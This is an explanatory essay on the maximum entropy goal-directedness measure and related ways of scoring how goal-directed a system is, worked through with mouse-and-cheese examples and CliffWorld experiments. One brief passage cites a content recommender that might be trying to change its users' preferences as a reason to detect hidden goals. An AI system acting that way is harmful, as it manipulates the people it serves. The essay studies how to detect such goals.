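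This definition uses a *causal influence diagram*, a graph whose arrows show which variables directly affect which others. Some variables are labelled as decisions and some as utilities. In the mouse example, the cheese's location affects the mouse's movement, and the movement affects whether the mouse gets the cheese. The observer then adds a utility variable to the graph as a hypothesis about what the mouse wants.

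### Soft-optimal policies and the 80% mouse

For a single decision, the maximum entropy policy has a simple form. Maximising entropy while holding expected utility fixed makes the logarithm of each action's probability equal to a constant plus a multiple of that action's expected utility. If β is the multiplier, then

$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid a,s])}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid a',s])}.$$

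This is a *soft-optimal policy*, and β is its *rationality parameter*. At β = 0, every action is equally likely. As β grows, better actions become more likely relative to worse ones, and at infinity the policy takes only the best ones. When β is negative, worse actions are more likely than better ones.

Ramachandran and Amir assumed a similar exponential form in their Bayesian method, but in MEG it follows from the principle of maximum entropy. This form makes serious mistakes much rarer than slight ones. When β is 1, an action worth one unit less than the best is 2.7 times less likely than the best, and one worth ten units less is about 22,000 times less likely. A soft-optimal policy therefore describes the average chess player from the previous section better than an ε-greedy policy does.

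For the mouse, the probability of going towards the cheese is $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta})$. This equals 0.8 when $e^{2\beta} = 4$, so β is ln 2. The best-fitting model is then identical to the mouse's own policy, with an expected log-probability of

$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 = -0.50.$$

Predicting at chance scores −0.69, so MEG is 0.19 nats. The paper labels this model with a utility of 0.8, but that is the success rate. With payoffs of +1 and −1, the expected utility is 0.6. This error does not affect the MEG score.

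| Success rate | Expected utility | β | Expected log-probability | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.20 | −0.67 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.69 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.10 | −0.33 | 0.37 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 2.30 | −0.06 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 1 | ∞ | 0 | 0.69 |

A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two moves. Improving from 90% to 100% accuracy adds nearly as much to the score as improving from 50% to 90%. A mouse that goes the wrong way 80% of the time also scores 0.19, with β at −ln 2.

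### Several decisions in a row

The value of a move can depend on what the system does later, and a soft-optimal system will go on making mistakes. The *soft Q-function* takes this into account by working backwards from the last of $n$ decisions:

$$Q_n(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[U_n \mid s,a],$$

$$Q_t(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[U_t + V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) \mid s,a\right], \qquad V_t(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln \sum_{a'} \exp(\beta Q_t(s,a')).$$

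$U_t$ is the utility at step $t$. The paper's version conditions on the next situation instead of the current one, which is apparently a misprint. The soft-optimal policy has the same form as before, with $Q_t$ in place of the expected utility.

$V_t$ is a softened maximum. Ziebart and colleagues note that replacing it with an ordinary maximum would turn the recursion into the standard method for finding an optimal policy. For positive β, the softened maximum is higher when several actions are good than when only one is. Two equally good actions raise it above their common value by (ln 2)/β.

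Suppose a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor five squares long, with cheese at the right-hand end, and can make two moves. Ending on the cheese is worth 1, ending anywhere else is worth 0, and β is ln 9, or about 2.2. If the mouse went right first, it is next to the cheese and moves right again with probability 9/10. If it went left first, it can no longer reach the cheese, so both moves are worth 0 and each has probability 1/2. The softened values of those two positions are (ln 10)/β and (ln 2)/β, so the mouse first moves right with probability 10/12.

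The mouse therefore reaches the cheese with probability 10/12 × 9/10, or 0.75, and each of the three failing paths has probability 1/12. The first move is less reliable than the second because two of the three failing paths begin with a move to the left. For a mouse that succeeds 75% of the time, this model's expected log-probability over the two moves is −0.84, compared with −1.39 for chance. MEG is the difference, 0.55.

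MacDermott and colleagues show that in a Markov decision process, each attainable expected utility has exactly one maximum entropy policy, and that this policy is soft-optimal for some β, which may be plus or minus infinity. The observer can therefore search for a single number, β, instead of searching a set of policies.

### Algorithm 1

The expected log-probability of the system's actions is a concave function of β, so an algorithm that keeps moving uphill will not get stuck on a lower peak. The slope is

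$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[U],$$

the system's expected utility minus the model's. Algorithm 1 starts from some β, computes the soft Q-function and the corresponding policy, and compares the two expected utilities. It then changes β by the difference times a learning rate and repeats these steps until β settles. If the system does better than the model, β goes up, and if it does worse, β goes down.

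For the 80% mouse, β starts at 0 and, with a learning rate of 1, moves to 0.60, 0.66 and 0.68, approaching 0.69. For the perfect mouse, the model always does slightly worse than the mouse, so β keeps growing. The score still converges, and is within 0.02 of its limit by β = 2.

An observer who has recordings of runs but not the policy can replace the expectation in the definition with an average over the runs. This estimate is consistent, as MacDermott and colleagues say, because its error disappears as the number of runs grows. But it is biased upwards, although they call it unbiased, because the observer chooses β to fit the same runs. For a coin-tossing mouse, the true value is 0, but a single trial always gives an estimate of 0.69, since β = ∞ perfectly fits a move towards the cheese and β = −∞ perfectly fits a move away. With ten trials, the estimate still averages about 0.05.

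### Why only expected utility matters

The slope in Algorithm 1 contains only one fact about the system, its expected utility. A stronger result follows from the soft Q recursion, although the MEG paper does not state it: in a Markov decision process, known-utility MEG depends on a policy *only* through its expected utility. The proof takes a few lines. For a soft-optimal policy,

$$\ln \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) = \beta Q_t(s_t,a_t) - \beta V_t(s_t).$$

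$Q_t$ is the expected value of $U_t + V_{t+1}$. When the observer adds up the terms for a whole run and averages over the runs that $\pi$ produces, each $V_{t+1}$ from one step cancels the $-V_{t+1}$ from the next. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \ln \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t)\right] = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}[V_1(s_1)].$$

The starting situation does not depend on the policy, so the only term that does is $\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]$. At the best β the slope is zero, which means that the soft-optimal policy and the system have the same expected utility. By the formula above, this soft-optimal policy then predicts the system exactly as well as it predicts itself, and its expected log-probability for its own actions is minus its entropy. With $n$ decisions,

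$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = n \ln A \;-\; \max_{\pi' :\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[U] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[U]} H(\pi').$$

MEG is therefore the entropy of random choice minus the highest entropy compatible with the system's expected utility. If the best β is infinite, this holds in the limit.

The lopsided mouse, which never misses cheese on the left and succeeds 60% of the time on the right, has an expected utility of 0.6. It therefore scores 0.19, the same as the mouse that succeeds 80% of the time on both sides. A mouse that always goes left is completely predictable, but it finds the cheese only half the time and scores 0. In the corridor, one mouse might always start to the right and then turn back a quarter of the time. Another might choose right with probability 0.75 at the start and never turn back. Both score 0.55.

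Known-utility MEG thus measures how hard it would be to reach the system's level of success by chance, more than how closely a goal fits each action. MacDermott and colleagues describe it in a footnote as capturing how likely the performance is to be an accident. An observer with a model of the environment could calculate the score from the system's average utility without seeing any of its actions. MEG's realistic treatment of mistakes matters less than it first appears to, because a system that makes strange mistakes gets the same score as one that makes typical mistakes if both earn the same expected utility.

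### The bounds and a faulty proof

MacDermott and colleagues prove three properties of MEG, one of which is that it always lies between zero and $n \ln A$, the entropy of random choice. A reader who reviewed the paper on an online forum objected that the original proof of the lower limit could not be correct, because log-probabilities have no lower bound. One author agreed that it was faulty, said he still believed the result, and replaced the proof.

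The corrected proof uses the uniformly random policy. No policy has higher entropy, so it is the maximum entropy policy for the expected utility it attains, and it therefore belongs to the set $\Pi_U$ for every goal. It predicts only as well as chance, so it scores 0. MEG is the best score in the set, so it can't be lower than 0.

In the same exchange, the author recalled without proof that MEG should rise with expected utility for policies that do better than random and fall with it for those that do worse. The expected-utility result confirms this, because the slope of MEG with respect to expected utility is the best-fitting β, which is positive in the first case and negative in the second.

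An optimal policy reaches the upper limit if it is the only optimal policy. This condition makes sense for a measure of evidence, because a system with several optimal choices could more easily have done well by accident. For example, if two of four moves at a single decision are tied for best, a system that always takes one of them scores ln 4 − ln 2, or 0.69, out of a possible 1.39. If every outcome has the same utility, every policy is optimal and MEG is 0.

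### No score for what a system cannot affect

A system always scores 0 for a utility function that its actions cannot influence. Suppose the proposed goal is for the cheese to be on the left. The mouse's movements may match the cheese's location perfectly, but that location is already fixed when the mouse moves. Every policy therefore has the same expected utility, so the maximum entropy policy is uniformly random and predicts the mouse's moves no better than chance. A measure based on correlation alone could give the mouse a high score.

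This property depends on whether the system could affect the outcome in the observer's causal model, and it does not require anyone to move the cheese and check whether the mouse follows.

### Scale invariance and ordinary inverse reinforcement learning

Finally, multiplying the utility function by any nonzero number or adding a constant to it doesn't change MEG. This matters because the units of utility are usually arbitrary. Doubling the mouse's payoffs to +2 and −2 raises the 80% mouse's expected utility from 0.6 to 1.2 and lowers β from 0.69 to 0.35, but the highest-entropy policy with that expected utility stays the same, and so does MEG. Values of β are therefore comparable only between systems scored with the same utility function in the same units.

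Ordinary maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning does not need this property because it solves a different problem. It starts from a list of *features*, such as how often a mouse gets cheese and how often it comes near a cat. As Gleave and Toyer explain, it then finds the policy with the highest causal entropy whose expected feature totals match those of the observed behaviour. Each feature adds a constraint, and solving the problem gives each feature a weight. The inferred utility function is the weighted sum of the features, so the original method can find only utility functions that are linear in the features.

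Matching features works well for learning from imperfect behaviour. Ziebart and colleagues tested it with the maximum causal entropy method on a simulated helicopter, using five recordings of 100 time steps in which noisy actions made the hovering worse than optimal. A rival method performed poorly because it looked for a cost function that made the recordings optimal, and none existed. The maximum causal entropy method learned a cost function whose optimal controller performed at least as well as the recordings, and often better.

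MEG starts with any utility function, linear or not, and constrains only its expected value. Skipping the set of policies and putting the utility function straight into the ordinary model amounts to fixing β at 1. MacDermott and colleagues note that researchers often do this with neural networks, but object that it has no formal justification and makes the result depend on the units of utility. The table shows the expected log-probabilities for the mouse.

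| | β fixed at 1, payoffs ±1 | β fixed at 1, payoffs ±2 | Best β, either payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect mouse | −0.13 | −0.018 | 0 |
| 80% mouse | −0.53 | −0.82 | −0.50 |

The paper illustrates the problem with scores of −0.13 and −0.018, which would mean that the mouse is more goal-directed towards twice the utility. Those scores belong to the perfect mouse, but the passage then gives a MEG of 0.19, which belongs to the 80% mouse. Doubling the payoffs makes the prediction worse for the 80% mouse, because the model then gives a probability of 0.98 to a move that happens only 80% of the time. That mouse's score falls below −0.69, the score for chance. The objection therefore holds for both mice, although the change of units raises the perfect mouse's score and lowers the 80% mouse's.

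### A total over all decisions

MEG adds up the evidence from every decision in a run. If a run consists of ten separate trials, the 80% mouse scores 1.93 nats, which equals its lead over chance in the ten-trial record in the first section. With four trials per run it scores 0.77 nats, more than the perfect mouse scores with one trial. MacDermott and colleagues explain that a larger decision problem offers more opportunities to see evidence of a goal. Their highest known-utility score, from a small gridworld, is 37.8 nats.

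The total depends on the length of a run, not on how many runs an observer has watched. More runs only make the estimate of the total more accurate, whereas in the agent-or-device test they can change the posterior itself.

Dividing MEG by the number of decisions compares long and short tasks more fairly when the decisions are alike, but it can mislead when many decisions have no effect on the goal. If the mouse has to make ten pointless moves after eating the cheese, its MEG stays the same, but its average per decision falls by a factor of eleven. The undivided total does not separate competence from the size of the task. A score of about 2 nats can come from three perfect choices between two moves or from a hundred choices that go the right way 60% of the time.

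## How is MEG measured when the goal is unknown, and what did the experiments show?

An observer may suspect that a system is steering something without knowing in which direction. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that might be trying to change its users' preferences, when nobody has a clear hypothesis about how. Known-utility MEG needs one stated utility function, so it cannot score such a system. Unknown-utility MEG takes a class $\mathcal{U}$ of candidate utility functions, scores the system against each, and keeps the highest score:

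$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\mathcal{U}}(\pi) = \max_{U \in \mathcal{U}} \mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi).$$

Adding a candidate to the class can raise this score but never lower it. The agent-or-device test is stricter because its agent mixture averages over goals, so each new goal takes some prior weight from the others. With four balloons, leaving the goal open lowers the agent mixture's log-probability by up to 1.39 nats, while MEG would apply no penalty. MEG's class therefore has to exclude utility functions that would fit any consistent behaviour.

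### Target variables

The observer can name *target variables* instead of listing candidate utility functions. The class then contains every utility function that depends only on those variables. If the only target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, the class is infinite, but rescaling or shifting a utility function doesn't change MEG, so there are only three cases to consider: the mouse prefers getting the cheese, prefers missing it, or is indifferent. The 80% mouse scores 0.19 nats in the first two cases, with β positive in one and negative in the other, and 0 in the third. Its unknown-utility MEG is therefore 0.19 nats, the same as when the observer knew the goal.

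The targets must include something the mouse can affect, or the score will be 0, but they can also include things it cannot affect. Suppose a mouse learns to fetch the cheese when a light is green and to stay away from it when the light is red, and each colour appears half the time. If the cheese is the only target, the mouse scores 0, because it gets the cheese half the time, as a random mouse would. If the light is the only target, it also scores 0, because it cannot change the light. If both are targets, the class of utility functions includes one that rewards getting the cheese when the light is green and not getting it when the light is red, and a mouse that never errs scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues make the same point about systems that receive an instruction as part of their input: MEG captures their goal-directedness fully only if the targets include the instruction.

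A wider class of utility functions can also separate systems that known-utility MEG cannot. In the five-square corridor from the previous section, the mouse that sometimes turned back and the mouse that never did both scored 0.55 for reaching the cheese. If the target is the square where the mouse finishes, the first mouse scores 0.65 and the second 0.82. The second mouse always finishes at one of the ends, whereas a random mouse finishes in the middle 50% of the time. The best-fitting utility function for the second mouse gives the right end the highest utility, the left end the next highest, and the middle far less than either.

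### Pseudo-terminal goals

An agent wants a *terminal* goal for its own sake and an *instrumental* goal as a means to something else. MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem about when MEG must treat an instrumental goal as if it were terminal, and call such goals *pseudo-terminal*.

Suppose a mouse's decisions can affect a target $T$ only through a mediator $S$. More exactly, once the observer knows $S$, the decisions give no further information about $T$. The mediator then *screens off* the target from the decisions, and the theorem states that

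$$\mathrm{MEG}_T \le \mathrm{MEG}_S.$$

For example, let $S$ be whether the mouse reaches the cheese and $T$ whether it eats the cheese. If the mouse reaches the cheese, it eats it with probability 0.9, because someone occasionally takes the cheese away at the last moment. If the mouse doesn't reach the cheese, it never eats it.

The proof converts a utility function of the target into one of the mediator. If eating is worth 1 and not eating is worth 0, then reaching the cheese is worth 0.9 and missing it is worth 0. In general, each value of the mediator gets the average utility of what follows from it:

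$$U_S(s) = \sum_t P(t \mid s)\, U_T(t).$$

The probabilities $P(t \mid s)$ do not depend on the policy, because $S$ screens off $T$. Every policy therefore has the same expected utility under $U_S$ as under $U_T$. The highest-entropy policy at each level of expected utility is also the same, so the two functions give every system the same score. The functions of the mediator thus include a match for every utility function of the target, and possibly others, so their maximum score is at least as high. The printed proof reverses this inclusion at one point, but its opening states it correctly.

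The score for a mediator can be higher than the score for the outcome it leads to. Suppose two tunnels lead to equally good pieces of cheese and the mouse always takes the left one. Every policy gets the cheese, so the mouse scores 0 for eating, but it scores 0.69 for which tunnel it enters. The mouse may take that tunnel only out of habit. A high score for a mediator is therefore weak evidence that the mouse is directed toward the outcomes that follow.

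The theorem would not hold without the screening condition. In the original example, a mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69 for the cheese but 0 for its own final position, because it finishes on the left and on the right equally often. The mouse's position affects whether it gets the cheese, but does not screen off that outcome, which also depends on where the cheese was. Position and cheese location together do screen it off, and the mouse scores 0.69 for that pair. An agent may want a mediator to take different values in different circumstances, and the theorem applies when the mediator includes enough of those circumstances to screen off the outcome.

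MacDermott and colleagues conclude that an observer need not look arbitrarily far ahead for evidence of a goal, because a system that is goal-directed towards next week must also be goal-directed towards tomorrow. This holds if "tomorrow" includes everything through which the decisions can affect next week, and if the system makes all the scored decisions before then. If tomorrow is Tuesday, for example, a decision made on Wednesday can affect next week without affecting anything on Tuesday.

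### Algorithm 2

With a large class, the observer has to search for the best utility function as well as the best β. Algorithm 2 does this for utility functions with adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network. It starts with some θ and β, computes the soft-optimal policy for them, and compares that policy with the system. It then updates both:

$$\beta \leftarrow \beta + \alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[U_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\theta,\beta}}[U_\theta]\right),$$

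$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla_\theta U_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\theta,\beta}}[\nabla_\theta U_\theta]\right).$$

Here α is the learning rate, and $\nabla_\theta U_\theta$ is the gradient of a run's total utility with respect to the parameters. The update for β is the same as in Algorithm 1. In the printed algorithm, the right-hand side of the update for θ starts with β instead of θ, which is plainly a misprint.

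For example, if θ gives each square of a grid its own utility, the update raises a square's utility when the system visits it more often than the model does and lowers it when the system visits it less often. The search stops changing θ when the model visits every square as often, on average, as the system does.

The slope of the predictive accuracy with respect to θ has a factor of β that the paper omits. The omission only changes the step size when β is positive, but it would make the search move downhill when β is negative, so an implementation should keep β positive or restore the factor. Keeping β positive loses no generality if the class of utility functions contains the negative of each of its members.

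With one number per square, the accuracy is a concave function of those numbers once β is absorbed into them, so the search can't get stuck on a lower peak. There is no such guarantee with a neural network, because its output depends on its weights in a complicated way. The search can stop at weights that no small change improves, even though a distant set would do better.

Algorithm 2 then gives a lower bound on unknown-utility MEG. The utility function it stops at belongs to the class, so its score cannot exceed the class maximum. The result is also a lower bound on the score for the target variables, because the functions a network can represent are a subset of all functions of those variables. A low result could mean that no goal predicts the behaviour well, or only that the search missed one that does.

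### CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions of MEG in CliffWorld, a grid 4 squares high and 10 wide. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, and the rest of the top row is a cliff. On each move, wind pushes the agent an extra square up, towards the cliff, with probability 0.3. The agent gets +10 on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else. A sensible route first moves down, away from the cliff, then across and back up.

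The experiments used the environment's own payoffs for the known-utility scores. For the unknown-utility scores, they searched over utility functions that depend on the agent's square, using a network with one hidden layer of 256 units. Unlike the known-utility calculation, this search depends on the network's random starting weights, so the reported scores are means of several runs.

### Larger goal regions

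In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues varied how easy the task was by changing the size of the goal region. The region covered 1, 2, 3 or 4 squares along both the top row and the right-hand column, counting from the corner. They scored an optimal policy for each region.

| Squares in each direction | Known-utility MEG | Unknown-utility MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
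| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

They think the values in the known-utility column fall because doing well on a goal is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation when more policies do well on it. They argue that unknown-utility MEG stays high because the policy heads for the nearest goal squares. It therefore does equally well on a narrower utility function that rewards only those squares, and few policies do well on that function. Their plots of where the agent spends its time support this, showing that with a goal region of four squares, the optimal policy still consistently heads for the same part of it.

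The gap between the columns arises because the narrower function also captures how regularly this policy chooses among equally good moves. An optimal policy can fall short of the maximum known-utility score only if other policies are equally good, so the 18.9 for the largest region implies many ties. If going to the nearest squares were the only optimal behaviour, the known-utility score would already reflect it. A planning program that always picks the first of several tied moves would be just as regular, without preferring those squares in any other sense. The mouse that always took the left-hand tunnel got its score in the same way.

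For a single goal square, the search failed to find the maximum. A network with 256 hidden units can represent any utility function on 40 squares, including the environment's own payoffs, which score 37.8. The true maximum over the class must be at least that high, yet the mean result is 34.3, and the shortfall of 3.5 nats is larger than the ± figure. Each run gives a lower bound on the maximum, so the highest run is more informative than the average. Running the search once from the environment's own payoffs would have removed the shortfall. For larger regions, the table doesn't show how far the search fell short, so the true unknown-utility scores could differ from one another in ways these figures don't reflect.

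The known-utility score also rises from 16.8 to 18.9 when the region grows from three squares to four, although the paper's text describes only a decrease. A larger goal is easier to reach, but it doesn't necessarily have more optimal policies. Suppose a mouse is midway between two equally distant pieces of cheese and earns utility for each step it spends on one. Both directions are equally good first moves. If someone adds a third piece immediately to the mouse's left, there is more cheese but only one best first move, so making that move now raises the mouse's score. Something similar may happen in CliffWorld with four squares, when the goal fills the whole right-hand column and begins three squares nearer along the top row, but this is a guess because the paper doesn't list the tied moves.

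### Policies that make mistakes

The other experiment used ε-greedy policies with ε from 0.1 to 0.9, scored against the environment's payoffs and against the network's class.

| ε | Known-utility MEG | Unknown-utility MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 ± 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 ± 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 ± 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 ± 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 ± 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 ± 0.003 |
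| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 ± 0.002 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 ± 0.003 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 ± 0.007 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the policy becomes more random, which MacDermott and colleagues expected. A nearly uniform policy doesn't look goal-directed towards any utility function.

The unknown-utility scores fall at roughly the rate that the added randomness alone would produce. No model can predict a policy's actions better than the policy's own action probabilities do, so adding randomness to an optimal policy lowers the maximum score. With four moves, one of them best, an ε of 0.1 lowers this maximum from 1.39 to 0.95 nats per decision, or 31%. The reported score of 26.1 is also 31% below 37.8, the best score available for the optimal policy.

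In the last rows, known-utility MEG stops falling and rises slightly, from 0.001 at ε = 0.8 to 0.008 at ε = 0.9. This makes sense if the random choice excludes the best action, as it does in the agent-or-device test. With four moves, such a policy is uniform at ε = 0.75. Beyond that, it chooses the best move less often than a uniform policy would, which also raises MEG. If the random choice could include the best action, the policy would keep getting closer to uniform until ε = 1.

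### The fall from 37.8 to 2.4

A much larger change goes unmentioned in the paper. The optimal policy for the single goal square has a known-utility MEG of 37.8, while the policy that takes the best action 90% of the time scores 2.4, which is 94% lower.

Known-utility MEG depends on the policy only through its expected utility, so mistakes that lose a lot of utility can produce a steep fall of this kind. An ε-greedy agent is as likely to step off the cliff as to make a harmless detour. A soft-optimal agent almost never steps off the cliff, so it can make many more detours before its expected utility drops to the same level.

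A single decision shows the size of the effect. Suppose one of four moves is best, two yield 1 unit less utility, and the last yields 20 units less, which is the difference in utility between the goal and the cliff. The table compares an ε-greedy policy at ε = 0.1 with the soft-optimal policy that has the same expected utility.

| Move | Utility lost | ε-greedy | Soft-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
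| Each small mistake | 1 | 0.033 | 0.31 |
| Cliff | 20 | 0.033 | 0.006 |

The soft-optimal policy takes the best move only 38% of the time, but loses no more utility on average than the ε-greedy policy. It predicts the ε-greedy policy poorly, so MEG is 0.26 nats, compared with 1.39 for a policy that always takes the best move. If the observer searches over all utility functions of the four outcomes, the best one treats every mistake as equally bad. The soft-optimal policy for that function matches the ε-greedy policy exactly, giving an MEG of 0.95 nats. Known-utility MEG therefore falls by a factor of five, while unknown-utility MEG falls by about a third, the same pattern as in the CliffWorld results.

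However, slips probably do not explain the whole fall in CliffWorld. The paper describes the same payoffs for both experiments but does not give the length of a run. If the agent chooses among four moves at each step, each decision contributes at most 1.39 nats, so a score of 37.8 requires at least 28 decisions. With the randomness at ε = 0.1, the unknown-utility score of 26.1 also requires at least 28 decisions, so a much shorter run cannot explain the fall.

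A rough calculation suggests that 2.4 nats is too low for a run of that length. The score means that some policy with the same expected utility departs from random play by only 2.4 nats over the whole run. An agent that starts nine columns from the goal and moves at random will be on the goal square after 28 moves about 1% of the time. An agent that takes the best move nine times out of ten should be there far more often. Any policy that matches its expected utility would need to spend nearly as much time on the goal, since no other square has a positive payoff. Raising a probability from 1% to 70% takes at least 2.6 nats, which is more than the reported score.

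Different settings in the two experiments, or a search for β that stopped too early, could account for the rest. MacDermott and colleagues leave such settings to their code, which adapts an algorithm from imitation, an open-source library for learning from demonstrations. Users of the library choose the run length. One of its tutorials runs a CliffWorld seven squares wide for 40 steps, while its documentation page *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning (MCE IRL)* uses 8. Until someone repeats both experiments with the same settings, the direction of the fall is better supported than its size.

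### Computation and access to the environment

MacDermott and colleagues ran these experiments on a personal laptop and call them preliminary. They warn that MEG may be intractable in high-dimensional settings. The reason is that the algorithm in imitation is *tabular*, meaning it keeps a separate entry for every state, and it works backwards through all the states at every time step. In CliffWorld, 28 decisions with four moves on 40 squares require 4,480 action values, which Algorithm 2 has to recompute after every update. A world with ten objects that could each be on any of 40 squares would have about 10¹⁶ states.

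For larger problems, an observer could estimate the soft Q-function and expected utilities from samples. Gleave and Toyer report that two related methods for inferring utility functions, Guided Cost Learning and Adversarial IRL, have scaled to continuous control tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. With estimates in place of exact values, though, Algorithm 2 would give only an *approximate* lower bound. Errors could push the reported score above the true one, so a high score would no longer guarantee that a goal predicts the behaviour that well. Xu and Rivera, in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), also regard the most rigorous definitions of goal-directedness as difficult to compute.

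Measuring MEG also requires access to the environment, because the observer must know how much utility other policies would have earned, and recordings can show only what the system did and earned. For example, records of a mouse that always turns left don't show what is in the right-hand tunnel. Turning left is evidence of a goal if that tunnel has no cheese, but not if it has equally good cheese. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that nobody can compute MEG from observational data alone.

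In principle, the observer can run different policies in the environment and measure the target variables instead of building an explicit causal model. This also avoids the errors that hidden common causes can introduce when someone infers a causal model from records. The tabular algorithm, however, requires the complete table of transition probabilities as input. This table is available for CliffWorld, but a content recommender's environment includes its users, so the observer would have to try other recommendation policies on them or simulate how they respond.

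## Do the two measures agree about the same behaviour?

Neither paper applies both measures to the same data, though MacDermott and colleagues call the agent-or-device test the work most closely related to their own and list differences in method. The measures are easy to compare for a mouse that chooses between left and right, because both formulas are then short enough to work out by hand. The scores below are for imaginary mice and are new calculations from the two papers' formulas.

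### Three mice, ten choices each

Each mouse makes ten choices, five with the cheese on the left and five with it on the right. Mouse A reaches the cheese four times out of five on each side. Mouse B reaches it all five times on the left but only three times on the right. A third mouse reaches it all ten times. In the agent-or-device test, reaching the cheese is the only candidate goal, and the devices are rules that depend on which side the cheese is on. To compute MEG, we treat the mouse's observed success rate as its policy.

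| | Mouse A | Mouse B | Perfect mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes, left and right | 4/5 and 4/5 | 5/5 and 3/5 | 5/5 and 5/5 |
| Agent likelihood | 1/495 | 1/495 | 1/11 |
| Device likelihood | 1/900 | 1/360 | 1/36 |
| Posterior for "agent" | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| MEG per choice, in nats | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.69 |

The agent-or-device test leans towards "agent" for mouse A and towards "device" for mouse B, with a probability of 0.58 for "device". Both mice made two mistakes in ten choices, so their agent likelihoods are equal. But mouse B went left on seven of the ten trials and was completely predictable when the cheese was on the left, so a rule with a separate reaction for each side fits mouse B better than mouse A. MEG gives both mice the same score because it depends only on expected utility, which is the same for both.

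The perfect mouse has the highest MEG possible for a choice between two moves, but its posterior probability of being an agent is only 0.77, because a reflex also predicts its every move. The agent description leads by 1.19 nats.

These disagreements are mild, because ten choices cannot move the posterior far. The disagreement is much larger for a mouse that tosses a coin for 1,000 choices. If it goes the right way exactly half the time on each side, its MEG is 0, but its posterior for "agent" is 0.93. An agent with an error rate of one half and a device whose reaction probabilities are both one half behave exactly like this mouse. The agent description has one number to estimate instead of two, so the odds in its favour grow with the square root of the number of choices. The posterior is also 0.93 for a mouse that goes the right way 55% of the time on each side.

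In the grid with four balloons, the test instead classified random moves as a device. In both cases, the classification of random behaviour depends on which of the two classes describes it more compactly, and has little to do with goals.

### A reflex or chance as the rival

The two measures disagree partly because the agent-or-device test compares the agent hypothesis with a mixture of devices, while maximum entropy goal-directedness compares it with chance. If chance replaces the device mixture in the test, the posterior for "agent" becomes 0.67 for both mouse A and mouse B, and 0.99 for the perfect mouse. The test distinguishes mouse A from mouse B only because the device mixture includes reflexes.

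The opposite exchange doesn't work. MEG uses the best-fitting member of a class, and the best-fitting reflex for mouse A goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8 on each side, exactly as the goal-based model predicts, so the difference is 0. For mouse B, the best reflex has a negative log-likelihood of 3.37 nats and the goal has 5.00, so the score would be negative. In a Markov decision process, any policy that depends on the current state is a rule for reacting to that state, so the best such rule always fits at least as well as the best goal. A measure that takes the best fit needs either a rival model with nothing to fit, such as uniform chance, or a penalty for fitting.

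MacDermott and colleagues accurately describe the MEG score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one. A high score therefore does little to rule out a reflex. A simple reflex that always finds the cheese gets the full score of 0.69.

Xu and Rivera also use random behaviour as the alternative, but they compare two ways of generating a whole policy. The first picks a policy at random. The second picks a utility function at random and then a policy that is optimal, or nearly optimal, for it. Their score is the probability of the observed policy under the second method divided by its probability under the first. The mouse has four deterministic policies: towards the cheese, away from it, always left and always right. Random choice gives each a probability of 1/4. If the random utility functions depend only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, going towards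 it is optimal for half of them and going away is optimal for the other half. Both policies therefore score 2, while always going left scores 0.

Xu and Rivera estimate the ratio by training a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart. They worry that random policies may be too easy to distinguish, in which case the classifier's outputs may cluster near 0 and 1 and cause numerical problems. They propose using a series of intermediate comparisons instead. For example, an observer could first compare policies that are optimal for arbitrary utility functions with random policies, then compare policies that are optimal for *sparse* utility functions, which reward only a few states or transitions, with those that are optimal for arbitrary ones. Multiplying the two ratios gives the original score. Xu and Rivera call the device mixture more elegant and regard their random policies as a rough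 approximation of it.

Vanessa Kosoy's definition combines features of both measures. For a given utility function, it takes the length of the shortest description of a policy that does at least as well as the observed one, then subtracts the length of the utility function's own description. The score is the largest difference over all utility functions. Like MEG, the score is an amount, but the rival explanation is a direct description of a mechanism, as in the agent-or-device test. An observer can therefore choose the rival explanation and the form of the answer separately. Xu and Rivera point out that computing Kosoy's score requires a maximum over all utility functions and all universal Turing machines.

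### When every move is optimal

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that chance and optimal behaviour can coincide. They imagine a mouse in a grid with no cheese, where every strategy is equally good, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese. They accept that MEG may already cover such cases, because it assigns a score of 0 to any utility function the system cannot affect. But they add that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours count as equally goal-directed towards the cheese.

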